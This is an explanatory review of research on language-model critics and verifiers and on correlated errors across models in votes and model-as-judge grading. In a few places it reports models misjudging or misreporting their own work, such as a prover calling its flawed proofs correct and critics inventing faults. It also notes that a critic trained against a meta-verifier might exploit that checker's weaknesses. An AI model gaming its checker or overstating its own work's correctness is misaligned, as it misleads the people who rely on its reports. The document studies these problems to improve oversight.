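Suppose a program contains five known bugs, and a critic raises eight objections, three of which each describe a different known bug. Its recall is 60% (three of five bugs), and its precision is 37.5% (three of eight objections). The other five objections count as invented faults. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, is 0.46.

The known errors may be natural ones that experts found and marked, or ones that researchers planted. Xi, Rao and Payan (2025) used language models to plant errors in peer-reviewed papers for *FLAWS*, producing 713 test cases, each with an error that undermines a key claim. Planting takes less effort and guarantees that there is an error to find, but planted errors may differ from natural ones in kind and difficulty.

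A list of known errors is rarely complete, so a test that relies on one may count an objection as invented when it describes a real fault that nobody had recorded. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) therefore treats its count of false errors in research papers as an upper limit, since its list contains only errors that the papers' authors disclosed. A test that scores only the verdict can make the opposite mistake and credit a critic for rejecting a wrong proof because of a fault that isn't there.

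### When most answers are already right

A critic's usefulness depends on how many of the drafts contain errors. Suppose a model writes 100 drafts, 90 of which are right, and a critic flags 80% of the wrong drafts and 20% of the right ones. The critic then flags 8 wrong drafts and 18 right ones, so only 8 of the 26 flagged drafts, or 31%, contain an error.

The model then revises all 26 drafts. If it corrects half of the 8 wrong drafts and makes a quarter of the 18 right ones wrong, it gains 4 right answers and loses 4.5. Accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%, even though the critic found most of the errors.

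The same critic would greatly help a weaker model. If only 50 of the 100 drafts were right, it would flag 40 wrong ones and 10 right ones, and revision would raise accuracy from 50% to 67.5%. At these rates, revision lowers accuracy once the model is right more than about 89% of the time.

Benchmarks often contain many more errors than ordinary work. *Sphinx* (2026), a test of code review, has 450 buggy changes and 50 bug-free ones for each programming language. On that mixture, 97% of the same critic's flags would be correct, but the share would be much lower on drafts that are mostly right.

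### Early critics, 2022 to 2024

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models to criticise summaries of short texts. They asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Other people then looked for problems, either alone or with eight critiques from a model. They found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with the critiques. The share of their objections that were valid was about the same, at 73% alone and 71% with the critiques.

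Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could say what the flaw was. The models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques, and this gap did not clearly close as models got larger.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to critique code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and tried to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than experienced contractors, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. But it also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than they did.

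A critique that makes more claims is more likely to identify the real bug, but also more likely to include a false claim. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. Their software generated 28 candidate critiques, added a bonus to each one's quality score for every passage it criticised, and chose the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus led to longer critiques, which caught more bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training a model.

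Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft, deleting some comments and occasionally adding their own, wrote critiques about as thorough as the model's but with fewer invented faults. They still reported more invented faults than people working alone.

McAleese and colleagues also applied the critic to ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably exaggerates the critic's effect, because the 24% covers only answers the critic flagged, and reading a critique may make a reviewer harsher.

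#### A model that reviews its own answer

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models could correct their own reasoning without help from people or other models. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again. In a second version, software used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the answer was right.

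| Model and question set | First answer | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The models could fix some wrong answers, but they could not tell which answers were wrong. Using the answer key kept them from changing right answers. On multiple-choice questions, repeated guessing could also raise scores, as in the debates where software locked in correct answers. The last column therefore overstates the models' ability to correct themselves.

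The wording of the prompt also mattered. Llama 2 initially scored 62.0% on GSM8K. After one review, its score fell to 46.5% with a prompt to find the problems if the answer was wrong, but only to 58.0% with a prompt to verify the answer and explain.

The title of Huang and colleagues' 2023 paper is too broad for newer models, because several small models in the 2026 debate experiments improved when they revised their answers on their own. The paper's results are still good evidence that asking a model to review its work does not by itself make its judgments of that work reliable.

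### Mathematical proofs

A mathematical proof is a demanding test for a critic because one wrong step can invalidate the rest. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent competition problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps as right or wrong. They marked 42% wrong, counting any step that built on an earlier mistake as wrong.

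Pandit and colleagues tested 29 critics. They report two different averages of the share of right steps accepted and the share of wrong steps caught, from which one can work out both shares:

| Critic | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% |

GPT-5 was the best critic, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% (the average of the shares of valid and flawed proofs it judged correctly). The weak critics rarely invented faults, but only because they approved nearly everything. In a debate, such a model would rarely challenge another model's proof, and its lack of objection would be almost no evidence that the proof was valid.

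The harmonic mean of the two shares rose from 61.5% for gpt-oss-120B at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6% at its highest. But the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely improved when Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote over as many as 16 quick reviews. If one quick review misses a gap in the argument, another by the same model will often miss it too.

#### Newer models and stricter prompts

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer critics on competition proofs that experts had graded. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were also less likely to reach the same verdict when given the same proof three times.

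Naik and colleagues describe two ways in which critics overlook an error. In one case, gpt-oss-120B repeated an invalid combination of inequalities and accepted it. In another, it supplied the missing part of an argument itself and then approved the proof as if it had been complete. One of their prompts makes use of this tendency by instructing the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair is substantial.

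However, a stricter prompt that demanded step-by-step grading reduced missed errors to almost none for most models but also made them reject many correct proofs. It lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. Twelve specialised prompts together caught nearly all of 140 known errors, but with individual prompts, models rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. When two other models used these prompts, about 15% of the errors they reported in faulty proofs did not match the recorded error, so the models sometimes rejected a faulty proof for the wrong reason.

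Naik and colleagues combined twelve reviews of each proof. They ran one general prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and accepted the proof if at least eight reviews approved it. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. Repeated quick readings had barely helped gpt-oss-20B, so the gain may come from making the model look for different kinds of error. The combined system used more compute than the single review it was compared with.

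*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports a small test on 21 proofs from research mathematics, which is less familiar material for critics. An ordinary review caught 8 of the 10 invalid proofs. A slower procedure, which checked each step and then reconsidered every step it had flagged, rejected all 10 but also failed to verify 3 valid proofs.

### Computer code

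Unlike the weak proof critics, critics of code often reject correct work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models on judging whether programs met their written requirements. The models often rejected correct programs even when the prompt asked only for a verdict, and the problem became severe with more elaborate prompts. Accepting faulty programs was often the less common error, though some models made it frequently on one set of bugs. Whether a critic tends to approve or object therefore seems to depend on the task and prompt as well as the model.

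Synthetic bugs can make critics look much better than they are in practice. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), five models reviewed 150 samples of code. The reported F1 score was 0.847 on synthetic bugs but 0.066 on real pull requests, which are proposed changes to existing programs. Some of this difference may come from real faults missing from the answer key, but a drop this large is a strong reason not to rely on synthetic bugs alone. A more expensive model is not necessarily a better critic, since Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6.

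Invented faults waste programmers' time when they have to read every comment. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), some tools produced more than seven false objections per pull request on average. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) followed code through several rounds of discussion and revision. Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 flagged defects cautiously and missed many, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 balanced missed and invented defects better.

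### Research papers

Errors in a research paper can be harder to find because they may be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing or deleting text. GPT-5.5 caught 71, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 59 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42. A commercial reviewing tool, Refine.ink, caught 57 at about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

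Together, the systems caught 93 errors. Running the same model three times did not uncover more, so the gain came from using different systems. The remaining seven errors were all omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission.

Like oracle accuracy, the figure of 93 is only an upper limit on what a user could get from the pooled comments. The eleven systems in Litvak's main comparison made 3,641 comments on the ten papers. Many of these will be duplicates, and some will concern real problems already in the papers, but Litvak did not measure how many were false. Litvak also used a language model to match comments to the planted errors, and checked only some of the results.

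*To Err Is Human* (2025) gives the missing precision figure, though for a different checker and a different field. Experts examined 316 of the checker's reported errors in published AI papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). In a separate test, the checker found 60.0% of 90 planted errors.

### Training a critic and checking its critiques

Developers can train critics with the same methods they use to train models that answer questions. But training a model to answer questions does not seem to be enough to make it a good critic. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that when models were trained to solve problems, their ability to judge their own solutions did not improve correspondingly. Training them only to judge their solutions improved their problem solving about as much as direct practice did, and made their reasoning much shorter.

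Rewarding a critic only for the right verdict leaves its explanation unchecked. Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0 because of a mistake in its third step. A critic that gives it 0 but marks the fifth step as wrong, when that step is fine, still gets the full reward. Training could therefore produce accurate scores with invented explanations.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, addressed this with a second model that checks the critic. The procedure was as follows:

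1. Experts scored proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed).
2. The critic learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts' score.
3. Experts then scored the critiques themselves, according to whether the faults existed and justified the score.
4. A second model, which Shao and colleagues call a meta-verifier, learned to predict these new scores.
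5. The critic trained further, with its earlier reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's score. A correct verdict with an invented explanation now earned little.

The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the critic's scores stayed the same. However, these quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the critic had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the improvement could come from critiques that exploit the meta-verifier's weaknesses. Ratings by experts not involved in the training would have been stronger evidence.

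The second check is useful only if judging an objection is easier than finding the fault. Shao and colleagues believe it is. In the example with 26 flagged drafts, suppose the second model confirms 90% of the correct flags and 30% of the false ones. About 7 wrong drafts and 5 right ones would remain flagged, and the same revision would raise accuracy from 90% to about 92% instead of lowering it. This can work even if the second model makes some mistakes, as long as it doesn't share most of the critic's.

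Shao and colleagues then trained a model to write proofs and assess them honestly. Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate critic easily found errors. The new reward weighted the proof at 0.76 and the self-assessment at 0.24. A worthless proof therefore earned 0.24 if the model described its faults accurately, and nothing if the model claimed the proof was perfect.

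For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote many proofs, reviewed each 64 times and used the criticism to write better ones. Human experts graded the final proofs and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. This score supports the system as a whole but does not show how much the meta-verifier contributed. The model also used far more computation than a single answer would need.

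### A model's own answers and those of others

A model may overlook an error in its own work because it still has the belief that caused the error. But comparing how well it catches its own errors with how well it catches other models' errors can mislead, because some models make subtler mistakes. In Pandit and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both had the most trouble catching errors in Gemini's proofs. All three models that wrote the proofs caught errors more easily in those by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three.

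*Verification Mirage* (2026) tests whether models are especially lenient towards their own wrong answers to questions about medical images. It controls for how readily each critic accepts wrong answers and how readily critics in general accept each model's errors. All six models were more lenient towards their own errors than these two factors would predict. This could be because a model has the same blind spots when it critiques as when it answers, or because the style of answering is familiar.

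The pattern may not hold for every task. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well models find invalid references in bibliographies. All three critics had the most trouble with references invented by a language model. GPT-5.1, one of the critics, had written these references, but the other two also found them hardest, so the problem wasn't specific to a model checking its own work.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared reviews by the same model with reviews by different models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean and planted five errors in each. Opus in a fresh session, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models then reviewed them. The F1 score of the best GPT-5.4 reviews (32.3%) was not significantly higher than that of the Opus reviews (28.6%).

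The difference was clearer with pairs of reviews. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Opus caught 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, catching 76 errors to the mixed pair's 82 on the same material, and that difference was not statistically significant. Much of the benefit may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better critic than Opus rather than from using two different models.

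Opus did better on code (an F1 score of 40.7% against 37.2%), while GPT-5.4 did better on tutorials (42.1% against 24.5%). Song's matching software was crude and may have penalised Opus, because it looked for Korean keywords and many of the Opus reviews were in English. The 56.7% is also the highest result for mixed pairs, which ranged from 44.7% to 56.7% across different runs, compared with 30.0% to 42.7% for pairs of Opus reviews.

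### Checks from outside the model

Sometimes a test can settle whether a critique is right. If a critic claims that a program crashes on an empty list, a programmer can run the program on an empty list. A proof assistant can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. If such a check removed all 18 false flags from the example above, the same revision would raise accuracy from 90% to 94%.

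McAleese and colleagues note that self-correction has generally succeeded more clearly when the model received new information. Huang and colleagues' answer key is an extreme case of such information. These comparisons are indirect because the models and tasks differ, but they are consistent with the arithmetic showing that protecting right answers from false objections can matter as much as finding more errors.

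Outside checks also have gaps. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, the critics almost never noticed code that sends a database one request per item instead of a single request for all of them. Such code gives the right output, so a test that looks only at the output would miss the problem too. Naik and colleagues note that the ambiguity of ordinary proofs still causes problems for current methods of translating them into formal language. For a summary or a psychology paper, there is often no test to run, so a person has to examine each objection.

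### Stated severity and certainty

A critic could save people a lot of work if its most serious or most confident objections were most likely to be right. Few studies measure this. Most report how many errors a critic finds, and some report how many it invents, but hardly any check whether its confidence is calibrated.

In the available tests, models without special training mostly did poorly. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), Qwen3-8B rated nearly all answers 10 out of 10, and about half the answers at every rating were right. Training spread the ratings out and brought them much closer to actual accuracy. *HALLMARK* found that the confidence scores of two open-weight models were practically useless for deciding which flagged references to check first.

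A critic's verdict can still help rank answers. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared a model's judgment of its own answer with the average probability of the answer's tokens. On a set of hard science questions, the model's judgment was considerably better for several models at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In some settings, however, it improved ranking but worsened calibration, and its value varied between models and tasks. Because these judgments were of whole answers, the results provide little evidence about whether individual objections are right.

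Severity labels are a separate problem because people may agree that an error exists but disagree about whether it matters. In *To Err Is Human*, the AI checker and the human experts agreed on 62 of the 100 errors that at least one side called substantive.

Song provides the most direct test of whether severity labels help separate real faults from false ones. Critics from a different developer than the author model labelled 70.0% of their correct objections "major" or "critical", but also 54.7% of their false ones. About 30% of these critics' objections were correct. A programmer who read only the serious ones would raise that share to about 35% but miss almost a third of the real errors. Opus's labels were more informative. It gave those two labels to 54.5% of its correct objections and 28.2% of its false ones. If 30% of its objections were correct, reading only the serious ones would raise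 that share to about 45% but miss almost half of the real errors. Some of the "false" objections may have described real faults that Song had not planted, so the labels could be somewhat better than these figures indicate.

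## Large comparisons of which questions models get wrong

A vote can correct a model's mistake only if enough of the other models avoid it. Public leaderboards store many models' answers to the same questions, so researchers can count shared mistakes without building an ensemble. These counts cover far more models than most experiments do, but they don't show why two models share a mistake. The cause could be a common misconception, a misleading question or an error in the answer key.

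### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers on two leaderboards. The Hugging Face leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's Helm leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same option on the questions that both got wrong.

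| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong options at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above the expected level | 100% | 97.5% |

Some pairs of models made nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A voting ensemble that included both would in effect count one model twice.

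On Hugging Face, models agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often if they had the same developer, and 7.6 points more often if they had the same base architecture. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, but accuracy had a larger effect. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy, compared with 5 points more often on Hugging Face. The most accurate models, which a user would naturally pick for an ensemble, therefore tend to make the most similar mistakes.

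### Similarity beyond chance

Two independent models with 90% accuracy both answer correctly 81% of the time, so raw agreement says little about shared errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

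Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. If each model is right on 80% of four-option questions, both would be right 64% of the time and give the same wrong answer 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If two models with these accuracies actually agree on 75% of the questions, their CAPA is (75 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3) = 0.28. Independent models score 0, and a negative score means that the models agree less often than expected by chance. The full version uses the probabilities of all the options, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

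Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both question sets. This agrees with the finding of Kim and colleagues, but it is not independent evidence, because both teams drew on the same Hugging Face leaderboard.

Accurate models could also look more alike because the questions they still miss are harder or have mistakes in the answer key. If 3% of the answers in a key were wrong, two models that answered every question correctly would be marked wrong on exactly those questions, with the same answer each time. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably does not explain the trend, but this finding does not rule out faulty keys.

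### When one model grades another

Kim and colleagues also used strong models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. The overrating was often greater for models from the judge's own developer.

An invented example shows why. A judge is right on 80 of 100 four-option questions, a weaker model is right on 60, and both are right on 55, so both are wrong on 15. If they choose the same wrong answer on 9 of these, the judge marks 55 + 9 = 64 of the weaker model's answers as correct, which is 4 too many. If they agreed on only a third of the 15, as expected by chance, the score would be 60, the true figure. If the weaker model judges the stronger one, the score is again 64, but this is 16 too low, because the weaker model marks the stronger model's right answers as wrong on questions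 it gets wrong itself.

Models that judge written answers have a similar bias. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models with errors similar to their own, even after a statistical adjustment for accuracy. This correlation does not establish a cause, but it suggests that choosing a judge or critic from another company does not by itself prevent the bias.

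### Wrong options that attract everyone

Kim and colleagues' chance level assumes that models are equally likely to choose any wrong option. Some wrong options are usually more plausible than others, and models may also choose certain answer letters more often. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, examined 24 models and found that this letter bias was the largest pattern in their errors beyond overall skill, although much of it came from one very small model.

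In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) allowed for such preferences when comparing GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The expected rates below come from reshuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserves its preferences.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both missed | Same wrong answer | Expected |
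|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The difference for Opus is not statistically significant, and each row is based on only a few questions. Some of these questions may be faulty. On one of them, the answer key lists B, but all four models chose D.

Models that share a convention can also appear to share an error. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different developers all gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 GPQA questions. One of these questions asked for the energy of a reaction. All four models answered 1,900 kilojoules per mole, but the answer key expressed the same quantity per gram.

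Researchers can account for tempting wrong options by measuring two models' agreement against other models' answers instead of against random guessing. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) did this for 38 models on ten benchmarks. If most of the other models' wrong answers to a question are C, two models that both choose C add little to the measured similarity. After this correction, the average excess agreement was about 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. This modest figure still includes the effect of question difficulty, because the correction treats all questions as equally hard.

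Models still share some error when questions have no answer options to choose from. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on Fermi estimates, which are rough numerical guesses such as the number of piano tuners in a city. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, and removing questions with a suspect answer key changed the average error by only about 5%.

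An answer option that misleads every model harms a vote as much as a misconception they all learned. The cause does affect the remedy, because replacing one model with another can help if only some models share the misconception, but not if nearly every model picks the same misleading option.

### Forecasts of uncertain events

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and 0.78 when questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training were left out. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

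But forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even when they share no mistake. For example, forecasters might each give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads, give or take an independent error of typically 20 points. The result of the toss then moves everyone's error by 50 points in the same direction. The shared variance is 0.5² = 0.25 and each forecaster's own variance is 0.2² = 0.04, so the correlation between two forecasters' errors is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86.

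The human forecasters on Metaculus give a rough idea of how much of the 0.77 correlation comes from unpredictable outcomes. Their combined forecast had a Brier score (average squared error) of 0.084, while the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. If the models shared only an unpredictable error of 0.084 and their other errors were independent, the correlation would be about 0.5, so shared misjudgments probably explain some of the rest. However, the forecasters could follow the news while a question was open, whereas the models saw only its title and background, so the events were harder for the models to predict.

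Combining models can still help when correlation is high. Spiro's figures imply that the average of the three forecasts would have had a Brier score of about 0.150, slightly better than the 0.161 of Claude, the best single model. But averaging cannot remove a bias that all the models share, and all three overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 points.

### A vote on Colombian law

In October 2026, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* how 15 models answered 305 legal questions without internet access. Each question had four options, one of them right.

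| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weakest model (Command R) | 57.7% |
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote | 84.3% |
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

The vote scored about 10 points higher than the average model and beat 11 of the 15 models, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together. It would have helped someone who didn't know which models were good at Colombian law, but not someone who already knew to use Gemini.

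Shared errors held the vote back, since 15 models this accurate would almost always produce the right majority if their errors were independent. But an equal vote also gives weak models too much influence. Eleven of the 15 models scored between 58% and 80%. If errors were independent, the best weight for a model with accuracy p on a four-option question would be ln(3p / (1 − p)), which is 3.35 for Gemini and 1.41 for Command R. The comparison does not include a weighted vote or a vote among the four strongest models, either of which might have come closer to Gemini's accuracy or exceeded it.

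Manrique and colleagues also report that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure, too, needs to be compared with chance. If it is the share of these models that chose the most popular wrong option, it is 100% whenever only one model fails, and averages 67% when two models pick among three wrong options at random. *ADAGE* (2026), which tested 14 models on proverbs, has a similar problem. On its Amharic questions, where the models did little better than guessing, just over half of the wrong answers were the most popular wrong option. *ADAGE* compares this with 33% for an even spread, but ten models picking among three wrong options at random would average 49%.

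The same measure gives clearer evidence when there are more models and more options. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 ten-option questions that all 37 of its models had missed. If the models had chosen at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100%.

### Oracle accuracy and lucky guesses

Manrique and colleagues take the 98.4%, which is the group's oracle accuracy, as a sign that the models collectively "know" the answers. But fifteen people guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer with a probability of

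1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7%

Oracle accuracy on multiple-choice questions approaches 100% as a group grows, even if every member guesses at random. A group of random guessers would miss about 4 of the 305 questions, while the models missed 5.

The models were not guessing on most questions, and all 15 were right on 95 of them. But on another 22, only one to three models were right, fewer than the average of 3.75 expected from guessing. Without these 22 questions, the group's oracle accuracy falls to 91.1%, barely above Gemini's score. This count may be too strict, since one or two strong models can know something that the others don't, but much of the apparent room for improvement comes from questions that only a few models got right.

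Some of these answers were almost certainly luck. Two of the hardest questions were about a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and one model got one of them right. Another question depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. One question had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

Researchers could estimate how much of the gap between the vote's accuracy and the oracle accuracy reflects real knowledge by asking each model the same questions several times, with the options in a different order each time, and counting only the questions it consistently gets right. The jury study by Rozza and colleagues showed that part of the gap is recoverable.

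### Choosing the members of an ensemble

Models from different developers are usually somewhat more independent than closely related ones. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared models used as judges, including two copies of one base model that received the same further training with different random seeds. The correlations within each row of this table are comparable, but those in different rows are not:

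| Study | Closely related | Less closely related |
|---|---|---|
| *Hidden Clones* | Same family: 0.67 | Different families: 0.53 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Same base model and training, different seeds: 0.36 to 0.39 | Average pair of different models: 0.24 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Two answers from one model: 0.91 | Different models: 0.59 |

Using a different model therefore makes errors more independent than retraining or resampling the same one does. Whether two models share a developer is a less reliable guide to how similar their errors are. In the study of Fermi estimates, models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a judge from Google's Gemma family and a large judge from the Qwen family had more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different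 sizes.

The Colombian study also found that models clustered by ability rather than by developer. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the study's measure counted agreement on right answers, so accurate models were bound to look similar.

The evidence on fine-tuning is thinner. Two fine-tuned versions of a model differ least when only the random seed changes, and versions trained on different material may differ more. But the extra agreement between models with the same architecture suggests that a common starting point keeps versions similar. Changing only the prompt seems to make the least difference. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested programs by 12 models for 224 problems. Prompting had a negligible effect on whether programs failed together. Mixing models helped, but no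 ensemble beat the best single model.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if errors were independent, the best ensemble of a given size would consist of the most accurate models, so independence alone does not justify including a less accurate one. A weaker model helps only when it is right on questions that the stronger ones get wrong together. In a three-model vote that uses the best model's answer when all three disagree, the other two correct the best model when it is wrong and both are right, and wrongly overrule it when it is right and both give the same wrong answer. The vote is more accurate than the best model only if the corrections outnumber the wrongly overruled answers. A user can count both on a few hundred labelled questions from the intended task.

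Results from the fact-checking study support measuring errors directly. Replacing a judge's verdicts with those of the system whose errors least resembled the judge's improved accuracy by 10.0 points. Using the system whose errors were most similar improved it by 3.0 points. The study included only six such systems, so the pattern may not hold for others.

When no labelled questions are available, similarities in models' ordinary writing may hint at which models make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou used file compression to compare models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. Two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together, and the calculation removes similarity that comes only from using the same characters equally often. Excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the model pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity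 in meaning did not predict shared errors in this way, as excess agreement was 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar. They have not yet tested whether ensembles chosen by the compression measure give more right answers.

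## Multi-model systems in products and professional tasks

Companies usually test a multi-model product as a whole, on tasks like those its customers bring. Such a test can show that one product gives better answers than another, but it is weaker evidence for a particular way of combining models, because products also differ in their base models, search tools and prompts. Scoring the answers also doesn't measure how often users trusted a wrong one.

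### One model drafts and another revises

Researcher is a tool in Microsoft Copilot that searches the web and an organisation's own documents and writes a long report with citations. In the March 2026 blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (posted by gauravanand), Microsoft announced two features that combine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Council shows the user a separate report from each model. In Critique, one model plans the research, searches and writes a draft. A second model checks the draft for unreliable sources, gaps and uncited claims, then revises it. Microsoft describes no later step that compares the revision with the draft, so an error that the second model introduces could reach the user.

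Microsoft tested Critique on the benchmark introduced in *DRACO*. Zhong and colleagues (2026), who work at universities and at Perplexity, an AI search company, adapted the benchmark's 100 research tasks from requests to Perplexity's own system. Experts wrote roughly 39 criteria for each task, such as a fact that the report must state. A model judges whether the report meets each criterion, and some criteria count more than others.

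Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher (standard error 1.9) than the best system in the DRACO paper, Perplexity Deep Research with Claude Opus 4.6. A lead that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two products differ in much more than Critique. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, which used the same judge as Microsoft's, Opus 4.6 scored 7.7 points higher inside Perplexity's system than with Anthropic's own search and coding tools. The system around a model can therefore change its score by as much as the lead Microsoft reports.

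A fairer comparison is with Microsoft's single-model version of Researcher. Critique raised the score for breadth and depth by 3.33 points, for presentation by 3.04 and for factual accuracy by 2.58. These figures suggest an overall gain of about 3 points. If so, Researcher was already about 4 points ahead of Perplexity's system without Critique. The gain was statistically significant in eight of the ten subject areas, but not for academic questions or searches for hard-to-find facts, where the scores varied widely.

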